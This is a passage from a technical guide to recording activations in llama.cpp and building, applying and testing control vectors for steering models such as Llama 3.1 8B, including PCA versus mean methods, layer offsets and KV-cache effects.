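A recorder can run without errors and still save the wrong layer, the wrong token or rows in the wrong order. The best check is to run the same tokens through the original model in PyTorch and compare the results. `llama-debug`, the example program that uses the stock callback, helps with this. Its documentation in llama.cpp build 8064 recommends comparing the final scores first, and individual tensors only if the scores disagree.

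```
llama-debug -m model-f16.gguf -p "Paris is in France." --save-logits
```

This creates a folder called `data` with the logits in binary and text form, the prompt, and the token ids. llama.cpp saves logits only for the last token and doesn't save layer outputs. Feeding the saved token ids directly to PyTorch rules out differences between the two tokenizers, such as a missing beginning-of-text token.

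```python
ids = np.fromfile("data/llamacpp-model-f16-tokens.bin", dtype=np.int32)
cpp = np.fromfile("data/llamacpp-model-f16.bin", dtype=np.float32)

with torch.no_grad():
    ref = model(torch.tensor(ids[None].astype(np.int64)),
                output_hidden_states=True)

py = ref.logits[0, -1].float().numpy()
print(cpp.argmax() == py.argmax(), np.abs(cpp - py).max())

h = ref.hidden_states[14][0, -1].float().numpy()   # same point as l_out-13
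```

If the logits agree closely, the GGUF file and the tokens are fine, and any remaining disagreement comes from the recorder. The next check is the cosine similarity between `h` and the recorded row for layer 13 (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths), which should be very close to 1.

Layer 13's output corresponds to `hidden_states[14]` because Hugging Face's list of hidden states starts with the embeddings. The last entry in that list has already been normalized, so it corresponds to `result_norm`, not `l_out-31`. If the recorded layer 13 matches `hidden_states[13]` better than `hidden_states[14]`, the recorder is off by one.

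The queries and keys of Llama models won't match those of the original model entry by entry, even when everything works, because llama.cpp's conversion script reorders the numbers within each head to suit llama.cpp's version of the position rotation. The attention scores stay the same because the queries and keys are reordered in the same way.

The GGUF file for this check should hold 16-bit weights. Rounding error in a 4-bit file changes the activations, which makes a small bug hard to see. Once the recorder passes on the 16-bit file, the same code should work on the 4-bit file.

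### The importance-matrix collector

The callback's main production use is in `imatrix`, the tool it was written for. People who publish quantized models often run `imatrix` before quantizing, and its source is the best example of a recorder that handles large amounts of text.

llama.cpp's *imatrix.cpp* (build 6641) chooses what to collect by the type of operation and the name of the weights, and ignores the name of the result. It accepts a matrix multiplication if the weights belong to one of the model's layers (their names start with `blk.`), the input consists of 32-bit floats, and the batch has at least 16 tokens. A comment beside the last condition asks why the tool ignores small batches, so the reason was apparently lost. The output matrix, which turns the last layer's result into logits, counts only if the user asks for it. For mixture-of-experts models, the tool accepts every multiplication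 that goes through the experts.

Once the operation has run, the collector ignores the result and reads the operation's second source, `t->src[1]`, which is the vector going into the matrix. It adds *x*ⱼ² to a running total for each entry *j* of this vector and counts the tokens. Dividing each total by the count gives the average of *x*ⱼ² over the text.

That average matters because of how rounding affects the output. Suppose quantization changes the weights in one row of the matrix by small amounts δⱼ. The error in that row's output is the sum of δⱼ*x*ⱼ, and its average square is

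E[(Σⱼ δⱼ*x*ⱼ)²] = Σⱼ Σₖ δⱼδₖ E[*x*ⱼ*x*ₖ]

Rounding errors are positive about as often as negative, so the terms where *j* and *k* differ tend to cancel. What remains is approximately

Σⱼ δⱼ² E[*x*ⱼ²]

This is the usual squared rounding error, with each weight's term multiplied by the collected average. If two weights both have an error of 0.02, and their inputs have average squares of 4 and 0.01, the first contributes 400 times as much to the output error. The quantizer can therefore choose scales that round the first weight more accurately and the second less accurately. The exact formula differs between number formats.

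The totals take the same space however long the text is. In Llama 3.1 8B, the seven matrices in each layer have 38,912 inputs combined, so the totals for the whole model take about 5 MB. Some of that is redundant because the query, key and value matrices receive the same vector. Saving the layer outputs for a million tokens would take about 524 GB. A study that only needs averages can likewise add up activations in the callback and avoid large files.

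The collector's files are of limited use for interpretability because squaring removes the sign. They show how strongly an input is active on average but can't give a direction for steering. In llama.cpp (build 8461), the option `--show-statistics` prints summaries for each matrix without running the model. The tool can also merge files made from different texts by adding their totals and counts.

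For mixture-of-experts models, the collector keeps separate totals for each expert. If the text never activates some experts, the tool warns that the entry has only partial data. A probe on expert activations would also lack data for those experts. The usual remedy for both is to use text on more varied subjects.

### Rust, Python and servers

Rust programmers can avoid writing the callback by using `TensorCapture`, a type documented in llama_cpp_4's *Module tensor_capture*. A program creates it with a list of layers, such as 13, 20 and 27, and attaches it to the context settings before creating the context. After decoding, `capture.get(13)` returns the width, the number of tokens and the data, with each token's numbers stored together. The example also turns embeddings on, which normally makes llama.cpp treat every token as an output and so keep all the rows of the last layer. Comparing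 the number of tokens with the prompt length is still a good idea, in case llama.cpp split the prompt into several micro-batches.

llama-cpp-python, the most popular Python binding, gives easy access only to the final state, the vector after all layers. A test script in llama-rs, a Rust project, loads a 4-bit Qwen2.5 model through the binding with `embedding=True` and compares this vector with the project's own result.

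Reading a middle layer from Python takes more work. The callback is a field in llama.cpp's C settings, which a program can set through `ctypes`, Python's library for calling C code. The Python function then runs once for every node in the graph, which is slow during generation but tolerable for prompts. The program must also keep a reference to the wrapped function for as long as the context exists. If Python frees it, llama.cpp will call an invalid address and probably crash. For anything beyond a quick test, a small C++ recorder that writes a file to analyse in Python is easier to get right.

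The llama.cpp server has the same limit, because its embeddings endpoint uses the interface described above and returns only the final state. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, vLLM, a server program for larger graphics cards, can save the activations of chosen layers while it runs a model, for uses such as training small draft models and analysing a model's internals. It can also save the last layer's output before the final rescaling, which llama.cpp's embeddings can't provide. But vLLM is mainly built for a model's original weights, so it is of little help to someone who has only a quantized GGUF file and a home computer.

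## How built-in control vectors steer a model

llama.cpp reads a control vector from a GGUF file. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose layers llama.cpp numbers 0 to 31, the file holds up to 31 tensors, named `direction.1` to `direction.31`. Each is a list of 4,096 numbers, one for each dimension of the residual stream. The loader in llama.cpp's *add support for control vectors* accepts only 32-bit floats, so a file with all 31 tensors is about half a megabyte.

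The number in each direction's name is its layer number, so llama.cpp adds `direction.14` to `l_out-14`. llama.cpp never creates a tensor for layer 0, so built-in control vectors can't steer the first layer's output or the embeddings before it. This matters little in practice, since llama.cpp's instructions say that control vectors work better on layers above 10. If a file leaves out other layers, llama.cpp adds zeros there.

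Before using a vector, llama.cpp checks that the vector's width matches the model's, but not which model the vector came from. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have a width of 4,096, so a vector made for one loads into the other without an error, although the direction probably means nothing there. llama.cpp does reject LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weight changes loaded alongside a model, if they were made for a different model family.

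### From the file to the layer output

llama.cpp multiplies each direction by its steering strength while it loads the file. If the user gives several files, it scales each one and adds them together, layer by layer:

*d*ₙ = *s*₁ · *v*₁,ₙ + *s*₂ · *v*₂,ₙ + …

Here *v*₁,ₙ is the first file's direction for layer *n*, and *s*₁ is that file's strength. The llama.cpp feature request *llama-server hot swapping cvectors via API* (2024) gives a real example from creative writing, with a "debias" vector at full strength and an "ornate" language vector at 0.20. With these strengths, if an entry is 0.5 in the first file and −1.0 in the second, llama.cpp stores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. It keeps only the sums, so changing one strength requires recomputing them all from the files.

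llama.cpp then stores the sums in one tensor per layer, in the memory of the device that runs that layer. Even when a model is split between a graphics card and the CPU, none of the tensors has to be copied between devices during a run. For Llama 3.1 8B, they take 31 × 4,096 × 4 bytes, or 496 KiB.

Steering adds one operation to each steered layer. After the feed-forward result joins the residual stream, the compute graph adds the scaled direction, *h′* = *h* + *s* · *v*. The direction has one row and the layer output has one row per token, so ggml adds the same 4,096 numbers to every row. This takes 4,096 additions per token, while the same layer's feed-forward block needs about 176 million multiplications. The backend computes the addition along with the graph's other nodes, so it doesn't cause the stops that a callback does.

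llama.cpp gives the name `l_out` to the result after the addition. A callback that reads `l_out-14` in a steered model gets the steered activation, which matters to anyone who trains a probe on one run and applies it to another.

### Models that skip the addition

A control vector only works if the graph-building routine for the model's family includes the step that adds it to the activations. Without that step, llama.cpp loads the vector, prints no error, and produces the same answers as it would without the vector.

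llama.cpp has left out the control vector addition for some model families more than once. In June 2024, pull request 8060 added it to the routine for Command-R, a model family from Cohere. The same change corrected Qwen2 and the other families, and moved the addition into one shared function. New families still had to call that function, and some didn't until build b8416, almost two years later. No family in that build should lack the addition, but one added later could.

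To check that steering works, you can use the recorder from the earlier sections to record `l_out-13` for the same prompt with and without a vector that steers only layer 13. Steering changes nothing before that point, so the difference should equal *s* · *v* for every token, apart from rounding. If the difference is zero, the model isn't being steered. You can also check without writing code by setting a very high strength, such as 1,000. If the answer stays sensible, the vector isn't reaching the model.

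### The command line and the C function

A typical command looks like this:

```
llama-cli -m llama-3.1-8b-Q4_K_M.gguf \
    --control-vector-scaled happy.gguf 0.8 \
    --control-vector-layer-range 10 31 \
    -p "Sing a song"
```

The strength and range come from the example in llama.cpp's instructions. Debian's December 2025 manual page also lists `--control-vector`, which takes only a file name and uses a strength of 1. Users can repeat either option to combine vectors. Later builds may expect the file and strength joined by a colon, as in `happy.gguf:0.8`, so it helps to check `--help` after an update.

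The range includes both ends, so `10 31` steers 22 layers. Without this option, llama.cpp steers every layer from 1 to the last. A single range applies to all the files. Someone who wants one vector on layers 10 to 15 and another on layers 20 to 25 has to make a separate file for each, containing only the directions for its layers.

Programs set the vector through a C function, which was named `llama_control_vector_apply` when Vogel's code was added and `llama_apply_adapter_cvec` in 2025 builds. It may have become `llama_set_adapter_cvec` in 2026 builds. The `llama.h` header in each build has the right name. The function takes the context (the object that holds the state of a running model), an array of numbers, the array's length, the model's width, and the first and last layers to steer. It doesn't need a GGUF file. For example, the R package llamaR passes it an ordinary numeric vector.

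The array starts at layer 1, so layer *N* begins at position (*N* − 1) × width. Passing a null pointer turns steering off, but llama.cpp keeps the memory for later use.

Replacing a control vector with a shorter one leaves the old directions in the higher layers, because llama.cpp overwrites only the layers that the new array covers. If the first vector covered layers 1 to 31, the second covers layers 1 to 20, and the layer range is still 1 to 31, the model gets the new vector up to layer 20 and the old one above it. Passing a full-length array padded with zeros avoids this.

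### Why 0.8 means different things in different models

The strength multiplies the control vector, and its effect depends on the length of the residual stream vector. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Suppose that the layer output for some token is (3, 4) in model A and (60, 80) in model B. The lengths are 5 and 100. Both models use the direction *v* = (0.8, −0.6), which has length 1 and is at right angles to both layer outputs. With a strength of 5, the push is (4, −3) in both:

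| | Before | After | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, *s* = 5 | (3, 4) | (7, 1) | 45° |
| Model B, *s* = 5 | (60, 80) | (64, 77) | 2.9° |
| Model B, *s* = 100 | (60, 80) | (140, 20) | 45° |

The angle matters more than the size of the push, because the next layer first rescales the vector to a standard length. After that step, (7, 1) and (140, 20) are the same, so Model B needs twenty times the strength for the same change.

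It is better to choose the push as a fraction *r* of the layer output's length and work out the strength from that:

*s* = *r* · |*h*| / |*v*|

A callback can measure |*h*|, the length of the layer output, averaged over a few ordinary prompts. The average should leave out the first token, as with probes. With |*h*| = 12, |*v*| = 1 and a fraction of 0.3, the strength is 3.6. The same fraction may change two models' behaviour by different amounts, but it is a much better starting point than a strength copied from another model.

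The same problem exists inside one model. The residual stream usually gets longer from layer to layer, so a fixed strength is a larger push relative to the stream at layer 10 than at layer 31. Pushes also add up across layers. If the 22 directions in the example command were identical vectors of length 1, and the layers neither amplified nor reduced them, the total push after layer 31 would be 22 × 0.8 = 17.6. Real directions differ between layers, so the total is smaller, but a strength that works for a range is still usually too low for a single layer.

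Steering more layers isn't always better. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) approximates the effect of a prompt by steering, either at one layer or at all of them. It warns that the approximation is unlikely to be good at every layer, and that the layers where it is poor may add noise that carries through the rest of the model. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) controls the amount of steering mainly by changing which layers it steers, and relies less on the multiplier. llama.cpp has an option for the layer range and another for the strength, so it makes sense to try a narrow range in the middle of the model before raising the strength.

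### Every token gets the same push

ggml adds the direction to every row of the layer output, which includes the system prompt, the user's question and any document pasted into it. A vector for terseness therefore also changes how the model represents the document that it is supposed to summarize. In the Llama 2 experiments described earlier, the researchers added the vector only after the user's prompt.

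A llama.cpp control vector has one strength per layer for all tokens. *Steer Like the LLM* compared activation steering with prompting and found that an instruction in the prompt changes some tokens' activations much more than others, in patterns that seem predictable from the activations. The paper's method therefore uses a small probe to compute a factor for each token from its activation, and multiplies the global strength by that factor. The probe ends in a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so some tokens can be left unsteered.

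A program can at least leave the prompt alone, because llama.cpp uses whatever vector is set when a batch runs:

```cpp
std::vector<float> steer(31 * 4096, 0.0f);             // layers 1 to 31
for (int i = 0; i < 4096; i++)
    steer[(14 - 1) * 4096 + i] = 4.0f * v[i];          // layer 14, strength 4

int n = tokens.size();
llama_decode(ctx, llama_batch_get_one(tokens.data(), n - 1));       // vector off
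llama_synchronize(ctx);
llama_apply_adapter_cvec(ctx, steer.data(), steer.size(), 4096, 14, 14);
llama_decode(ctx, llama_batch_get_one(tokens.data() + n - 1, 1));   // vector on
```

The last prompt token runs with the vector on because the model computes the first word of the answer from that token. The synchronize call is a precaution that keeps the program from changing the directions before the graphics card finishes the batch.

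### One vector per context

Creating a context in llama.cpp also creates one control vector object and one KV cache. The context can hold many separate conversations, called sequences, but they all share the same control vector.

According to its manual, the llama.cpp server decodes requests from several users in parallel and puts their tokens into shared batches. Each batch runs through one compute graph with one control-vector addition per layer, so if the server starts with a cheerful vector, every user gets cheerful answers. Users can't change the vector's strength or turn it off for individual requests.

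A program can create two contexts from one loaded model, each with its own control vector and cache. The contexts share one copy of the weights in memory. For Llama 3.1 8B with a 16-bit cache, the second cache takes 128 KiB per token, or 512 MiB for 4,096 tokens, plus some working memory. Using two contexts also makes it convenient to compare steered and unsteered answers side by side.

### Old strengths stay in the KV cache

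If layer 14 is steered, the keys and values that the KV cache stores for layers 15 to 31 come from activations that already contain the push. (Layers 0 to 14 are unaffected, since llama.cpp adds the vector after layer 14's own attention.)

Changing a control vector's strength doesn't change what is already in the cache. Suppose a conversation has run for 300 tokens at strength 4, and the program then turns the vector off. The vector is no longer added for new tokens, but in 17 layers their attention still reads cached values from the 300 steered tokens. llama.cpp doesn't record the strength used for each cached token, and setting a new vector doesn't clear the cache.

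*Knowledge Packs* (2026) gives evidence that leftovers like these can affect the answer. The paper leaves the running model alone and edits only the cache. It takes the cached values from a "good" and a "bad" example, and adds a multiple of their difference to the values of the prompt:

*V*steered = *V*base + α · (*V*good − *V*bad)

Changing only the cached values was enough to steer both models that the paper tested, and the whole effect came from the middle third of the layers. Changing the keys as well cut coherence to 27% at α = 1. That figure doesn't carry over to llama.cpp, where a control vector changes the keys before the model rotates them according to each token's position. The model doesn't rotate values, and the result for them is the relevant one here because it shows that steering stored in the cache can change what the model writes.

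#### What the push does to attention

A little algebra shows how old and new strengths interact. Let *q*ᵢ be the query of the current token and *k*ⱼ the key of an earlier one, and let *a* and *b* be what the query and key matrices make of the direction *v*. If the two tokens were steered with strengths *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ, then, ignoring the rescaling and the position rotation, their attention score in the next layer is

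(*q*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ*a*) · (*k*ⱼ + *s*ⱼ*b*) = *q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ + *s*ᵢ *a*·*k*ⱼ + *s*ⱼ *q*ᵢ·*b* + *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ *a*·*b*

The first term on the right is the unsteered score. When every token has the same strength, each of the last two terms has the same value for all earlier tokens, so they don't affect the softmax, which depends only on differences between scores. The remaining term, *s*ᵢ *a*·*k*ⱼ, moves attention towards tokens whose keys line up with *a*, whether or not those tokens matter to the question.

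Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, in *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), call this attention rerouting and argue that it is a main reason steered models get worse at reasoning and at finding facts in their context. Their method, SKOP, steers the model without changing its attention to a small set of important tokens.

When strengths differ between tokens, the last two terms no longer cancel, so the model also gives more or less attention to the whole part of the conversation it processed at the old strength. In a real model, the rescaling and rotation make the cancellation inexact even at a constant strength, so this indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

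#### Contamination over a long conversation

Steering can cause problems through the cache even when the strength never changes. *Improving Activation Steering* (2026), a project page for a paper submitted to NeurIPS, calls this KV-cache contamination. In a multi-turn conversation, each steered token goes into the cache, and later tokens, which are also steered, read it repeatedly. The researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards persona traits and measured coherence and trait expression over up to ten turns. Steering looked good in a single turn, but coherence got worse as the conversation went on. Prompting alone stayed stable in the same test, so conversation length can't be the only cause.

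The proposed remedy, Gated Cropped Attention-Delta steering (GCAD), steers the model at an earlier point in the layer, the attention step. There it adds a signal derived from what a system prompt contributes to attention, and a gate controls the steering token by token. The changes are smaller, and later layers can process them as they would the effect of a real system prompt.

| | Standard steering | GCAD |
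|---|---|---|
| Average coherence drift | −18.6 | −1.9 |
| Trait expression at turn 10 | 78.0% | 93.1% |

Coherence improved a lot, and steering didn't get weaker. But these figures come from the group that invented GCAD, for one model of modest size. The comparison with prompting also doesn't show that the cache is the cause, because the standard method steers every new token as well as storing the old ones. A cleaner test would steer each answer as usual but rebuild the cache for earlier turns without steering before starting the next answer.

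To avoid steering earlier turns, a llama.cpp program can clear the cache before each turn, process everything before the last prompt token with the vector off, and turn the vector back on for that token and the answer. Clearing the cache without turning the vector off wouldn't help, since llama.cpp would steer the old turns again and store nearly the same keys and values. Reprocessing the history adds time to each turn, about four seconds for 4,000 tokens on a card that processes 1,000 tokens a second. A control vector can't implement GCAD because it acts only at the layer output, so GCAD would need changes to the graph-building code.

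### Changing vectors on a running server

The user with the "ornate" vector had built a web page with sliders for the strengths, but each time a slider moved, the page had to restart `llama-server` and reload the model. The server could already change the scale of LoRA adapters through a web request, and in December 2024 the user asked for the same feature for control vectors in issue 10685. The proposed `/cvectors` endpoint would list the loaded vectors and accept new scales.

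The issue was still open and unassigned in May 2026, so the stock server probably still needs a restart to change a vector. The C function can replace all the directions without a restart by sending half a megabyte to the graphics card. Someone willing to compile llama.cpp could add the missing request to the server. The alternatives are to write a small program around the C function or to run one server per vector, each with its own copy of the weights on the card.

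Anyone who adds the request also has to handle the cache. The server keeps a conversation's keys and values between requests to avoid reprocessing the whole history. If the user moves the slider in the middle of a chat, the cached values for earlier turns still reflect the old strength unless the server discards them, and the user would be judging the new setting by an answer partly steered by the old one.

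## How a control vector is made from contrasting prompts

llama.cpp makes control vectors with a separate program, `llama-cvector-generator`. It runs a GGUF model on pairs of prompts that differ in one trait, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and reduces the differences to one direction per layer. This command makes a vector for short answers:

```
llama-cvector-generator -m llama-3.1-8b-Q4_K_M.gguf -ngl 99 \
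    --positive-file terse.txt --negative-file wordy.txt \
    --method mean -o terse.gguf
```

The steps below follow llama.cpp's *cvector-generator.cpp* in build 8064.

### The prompt files

Each file holds one prompt per line, and prompts on the same line of the two files form a pair. To put a line break inside a prompt, the user types `\n`. If the files have different numbers of prompts, the program prints an error and continues with no prompts, so anything it writes after that message is useless.

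The program doesn't apply the model's chat template, so each line has to already contain the template's markers, which separate the system message, the user's question and the reply. The line should leave out the beginning-of-text token, because the program adds it for models that use one.

llama.cpp includes sample files with four pairs about mood. In one pair, the system message is "Act like a person who is extremely happy" or the same with "sad", and the user asks "Who are you?" The files also contain the start of the reply, which is "I'm the happiest person in this world" on the happy side and a sentence about a heavy weight on the chest on the sad side.

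Four pairs are enough to try the program but probably too few for a good vector. The first version, *Add `cvector-generator` example* (2024), which Christian Zhou-Zheng co-wrote, added variety automatically by attaching sentence openings, such as "The weather outside" and "Thank you for sharing", to every instruction. By default it used the first 64 from a list of 582. The update that added the averaging method, *cvector* (2024), removed this step, so users now have to supply complete prompts. The list was still in Debian's copy of llama.cpp build 7593, although the program no longer reads it.

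A short script can do the same job. Five instructions to be terse, each matched with one to be wordy, make 200 pairs when combined with 40 openings. It is best to use the same opening for both prompts in a pair, so that only the instruction differs.

### From layer outputs to rows of differences

For each pair, the program tokenizes both prompts and pads the end of the shorter one with space tokens until the lengths match. It runs the positive prompt and then the negative one, clearing the KV cache before each. An evaluation callback copies every layer output whose number of rows equals the number of tokens.

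That condition leaves out the last layer, which normally has a row only for the final token. It also makes the program stop with a failed check if a prompt is longer than one micro-batch, because no single micro-batch has the full number of rows. Raising the micro-batch size with `-ub` avoids this.

The program then subtracts the two sets token by token:

*d* = *h*⁺ − *h*⁻

where *h*⁺ is a layer output for one token of the positive prompt and *h*⁻ is the layer output at the same position in the negative prompt. This works best when the same position holds the same word. If "briefly" is one token and "in great detail" is three, every later token is out of line by two, and the program subtracts the activations of unrelated words. The sample mood files have this problem too, because the two replies use different words.

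Many rows are zero because attention only looks backwards, which makes the layer outputs identical until the first token where the prompts differ. The program deletes these rows, since averaging them in would only dilute the result. It deletes any row with no entry greater than 0.000001. Because it doesn't take absolute values, it would also delete a row made up entirely of negative numbers, but with 4,096 entries this practically never happens.

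If the prompts in a pair are 40 tokens long and first differ at the 12th, the program drops 11 rows and keeps 29 for each layer. With 200 such pairs, Llama 3.1 8B produces 5,800 rows in each of 31 layers, which take about 2.7 GiB of system memory. The program makes a second copy before computing the directions. Each row counts equally, so a pair with 290 differing tokens has ten times the influence of a pair with 29.

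### The mean and the principal component

The simpler method, `--method mean`, averages the *n* rows of a layer and scales the result to length 1:

*m* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *d*ᵢ
*v* = *m* / |*m*|

The default method, `pca`, looks for the direction along which the rows are longest, whichever way they point. This is the principal component, the unit vector *v* that maximizes

Σᵢ (*d*ᵢ · *v*)²

It is also the leading eigenvector of the matrix *S* = Σᵢ *d*ᵢ*d*ᵢᵀ. (An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix stretches without turning, and the leading one is the one it stretches most.) Computing every eigenvector of a large matrix is unnecessarily expensive when only the first matters, as Zhu, in *Power Iteration and Deflation*, points out. llama.cpp uses power iteration, which starts from a random vector and repeats one step:

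*v* ← *S* *v* / |*S* *v*|

Each multiplication stretches the part of *v* along the leading eigenvector more than the rest, so *v* gradually turns towards it. llama.cpp takes 1,000 steps by default, in groups of 100. The code tests for convergence but doesn't stop early when the test passes.

For a model with a width of 4,096, *S* has 16.8 million entries and takes 64 MiB, regardless of the number of input rows. candle-mi, a Rust interpretability library, instead uses a matrix with one row and one column per sample, which is much smaller when there are few samples. The first version of llama.cpp's generator did this part only on the CPU, and a later commit let it run on CUDA.

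#### When the two disagree

A little algebra shows how the methods are related:

(1/*n*) Σᵢ (*d*ᵢ · *v*)² = (*m* · *v*)² + variance of the *d*ᵢ · *v*

The mean method maximizes only *m* · *v*, while the principal component also depends on how much the differences vary from row to row. If the average difference is large compared with this variation, the two methods give similar directions. If the rows vary more in some unrelated way, the principal component can follow that variation and miss the trait. Misaligned words in the prompt pairs are a likely cause of such variation.

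Unusually long rows also affect the principal component more than they affect the mean. A row ten times as long as the others counts ten times as much in the mean and a hundred times as much in *S*.

llama.cpp's PCA leaves in the average row, *m*, which is usually the part that represents the trait. Many Python implementations of PCA, including scikit-learn's, subtract it first, which would be a mistake here.

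### Three pairs in two dimensions

Suppose a model's residual stream has only two numbers, and each pair of prompts gives one row:

| Pair | Terse prompt | Wordy prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 4) | (3, 2) | (2, 2) |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 3 | (6, 3) | (2, 1) | (4, 2) |

The average difference is (2.67, 1), with length 2.85, so the mean direction is (0.936, 0.351).

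For the principal component, the entries of *S* are the sums of squares and products of the differences:

*S* = [24 10; 10 9]

Starting from (1, 0), the first step gives (24, 10), and dividing by its length, 26, gives (0.923, 0.385). The next two steps give (0.899, 0.439) and (0.895, 0.446), and the sequence settles at (0.894, 0.447). This is the direction of (2, 1), and multiplying (2, 1) by *S* gives (58, 29), which is 29 times (2, 1). The directions from the two methods are only 6° apart.

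Now suppose the differences are (2, 4), (2, −5) and (2, 1). Every terse prompt still scores 2 higher on the first number, and the second number averages zero, so the mean direction is (1, 0). But the squares add up to 12 for the first number and 42 for the second, so the principal component is (0, 1), at right angles to the trait direction.

#### The sign

In the first example, starting from (−1, 0) would have given (−0.894, −0.447). Both answers are equally good, because squaring removes the sign and *S* stretches the two by the same amount. For the same reason, swapping the terse and wordy files would change every *d* to −*d* but leave *S* unchanged. The principal component therefore can't show which prompts were the terse ones, but the mean can, because the swap would reverse its sign.

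llama.cpp starts from random numbers between 0 and 1. In the toy example, that always leads to the positive answer. In a real model, the entries of the direction have mixed signs, so the result can come out either way. Each layer also gets its own start, so one file can push towards short answers at layer 14 and long ones at layer 15. A developer's note in *cvector* warns that the output is "randomly inverted" and links to a solution. The main program in build 8064 still writes the principal components to the file without checking their signs.

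The fix is to take the dot product of *v* with the average difference and flip *v* if the result is negative. For (0.894, 0.447) and (2.67, 1), the dot product is 2.83, so *v* already has the right sign. When the two vectors are almost at right angles, as in the second example, the dot product is close to zero and its sign means little. This usually indicates that the principal component isn't measuring the trait.

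### The written file, and a shift of one layer

The GGUF file contains the directions and three metadata entries: the file's type (`controlvector`), the number of directions, and a hint naming the model's family. The hint is coarse, since Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B files both normally give the family as `llama`.

Every method produces directions of length 1, which makes strengths easier to compare but discards how far apart the prompts' activations were. A layer where terse and wordy prompts barely differ is therefore steered as strongly as one where they differ a lot.

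The generator also numbers the directions one layer too high. It computes the first direction from `l_out-0` and names it `direction.1`, continuing to `l_out-30` and `direction.31`. But llama.cpp adds `direction.14` to `l_out-14`, so that layer receives the direction computed at `l_out-13`. This probably does little harm, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and neighbouring layers tend to have similar directions, but the offset matters to anyone comparing the file with their own recordings.

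Running the generator once with each method makes it possible to correct both problems:

```python
import numpy as np, gguf

def load(path):
    return {t.name: np.array(t.data) for t in gguf.GGUFReader(path).tensors}

def save(path, directions):                    # {layer number: vector}
    w = gguf.GGUFWriter(path, "controlvector")
    w.add_string("controlvector.model_hint", "llama")
    w.add_int32("controlvector.layer_count", len(directions))
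    for layer, v in directions.items():
        w.add_tensor(f"direction.{layer}", v.astype(np.float32))
    w.write_header_to_file()
    w.write_kv_data_to_file()
    w.write_tensors_to_file()
    w.close()

pca, mean = load("terse-pca.gguf"), load("terse-mean.gguf")
fixed = {}
for n in range(1, 31):
    p, m = pca[f"direction.{n+1}"], mean[f"direction.{n+1}"]
    print(n, p @ m)
    fixed[n] = p if p @ m >= 0 else -p
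save("terse-fixed.gguf", fixed)
```

Both vectors have length 1, so the printed number is their cosine similarity. Values near 1 or −1 mean the methods agree at that layer, apart from the sign. If values are near 0, the mean is the safer choice. It is probably the better default anyway, because its sign is always right and a few outlier rows affect it less.

### The Python route

Vogel's *repeng* (2024) is a Python library that computes control vectors in PyTorch, usually from a model's original weights. It also uses PCA on contrasting prompts, and repeng stores the result as a dictionary with one direction for each layer number. The main steps are short:

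```python
dataset = [DatasetEntry(positive=p, negative=n) for p, n in zip(terse, wordy)]
vector = ControlVector.train(model, tokenizer, dataset)
vector.export_gguf("terse.gguf")
```

According to repeng's documentation, users can then load the exported file in llama.cpp with any quantized version of the model. Repeng's training step needs about 16 GB of memory for Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits per weight, far more than llama.cpp's generator.

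repeng normally uses only the last token of each prompt, so the pairs don't have to line up word for word, but they should end in the same way, as with probes. Vogel warns that training doesn't work with mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral. llama.cpp's generator needs only the `l_out` tensors, which those models also have, so nothing in its code rules them out.

A vector made in Python has to match the GGUF model in three respects, and llama.cpp checks none of them.

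A direction computed from `hidden_states[15]` should be named `direction.14` because Hugging Face's list is offset by one. repeng accounts for this, but homemade PyTorch code often doesn't. In the generator's file, the direction from the same layer output is `direction.15`.

The prompts should use the same chat template as the conversations the vector will steer, because a missing or wrong marker changes the activations of the tokens after it. Even the example command for a Llama 3 model in llama.cpp's instructions has a stray end-of-message marker from a different template.

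A vector made for Llama 3 8B also loads into Llama 3.1 8B, and one made for a base model loads into its chat version. Fine-tuning may leave the vector's direction mostly intact, but the user should test the vector on the model that will run it.

### Testing a new vector

A control vector that loads without an error may still be bad. According to the commit log of *Add `cvector-generator` example*, an early version produced a file that loaded in llama.cpp but made the model write gibberish. A later version "clearly has the right idea, but makes the model incoherent".

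#### Held-out prompts

The test that takes the least compute doesn't generate any text. It uses 50 new contrast pairs, with instructions and topics that weren't in the prompt files, and a callback that records their layer outputs. At each layer, you count the pairs in which the terse prompt has a higher dot product with the direction than the wordy one. For a good direction, this should be nearly all of them. A count around 25 means the direction hasn't captured the trait, and a count near 0 means its sign is wrong.

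The next step is to steer the model on ordinary questions that don't mention length, such as how a bicycle stays upright or why bread rises. For a brevity vector, the measure is the number of words in the answers. For a mood vector, a person or another model has to judge the answers. The questions also need to be about topics unrelated to feelings, because a vector made from the sample files may only make words like "happiest" more likely.

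Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, compared steering methods on Qwen3-14B by the difference between the model's scores for possible first tokens and by a language model's judgment of complete answers. The first measure is much quicker, but it can't detect an answer that starts well and then deteriorates.

#### A random direction of the same length

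Any large enough push damages a model, and damage can look like success. A model that loses its thread may stop early, which shortens the average answer. To rule this out, run the same questions with random directions of length 1 at the same strengths. The `save` function above can write one:

```python
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
r = {n: rng.standard_normal(4096) for n in range(1, 31)}
save("random0.gguf", {n: v / np.linalg.norm(v) for n, v in r.items()})
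```

About five of these show roughly how much results normally vary. If they shorten answers as much as the terse vector does, the terse vector's effect isn't specific to brevity.

Random directions are a fairly easy control to beat, because a model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random vector mostly points in directions the model is less sensitive to. You can make a harder control by swapping the terse and wordy prompts in a random half of the pairs and running the generator again with `--method mean`. The new direction comes from the same text, but the trait mostly cancels out. This doesn't work with `pca`, which would return the same principal component as before.

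#### Both signs

If a strength of +*s* shortens the answers, −*s* should lengthen them. If both shorten them, the steering is probably damaging the model's output. The two effects can differ in size, since a model that already gives long answers has less room to lengthen them. The Hugging Face user trollkotze notes that different scales for the two signs can make sense, such as −2.0 and +1.5, which Vogel used in repeng's original emotion example.

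#### A sweep of strengths

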